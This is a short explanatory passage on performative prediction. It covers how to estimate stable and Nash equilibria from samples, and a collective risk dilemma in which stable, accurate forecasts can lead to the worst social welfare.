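Even when only one equilibrium exists, firms must estimate it from samples and need to know how precise their estimates are. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) develops statistical inference for both stable and Nash equilibria. For stable equilibria, it builds on repeated retraining and derives a lower bound on the asymptotic variance of any estimation method.

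### When the predicted people play a game

The people whose behaviour a model predicts may also affect one another. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies a collective risk dilemma, in which a group avoids a disaster only if enough members contribute. The members use the accuracy of earlier forecasts to decide whether to trust a new forecast of the group's behaviour.

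If people trust a forecast that nobody will contribute, nobody does, because a single contribution would be wasted. The forecast is accurate and stable, but the group suffers the disaster. Góis and colleagues find that searching for stable, accurate predictions can, with high probability, lead to the lowest possible social welfare in their setting. A forecaster who knows how people come to trust forecasts can achieve a better trade-off between accuracy and welfare.
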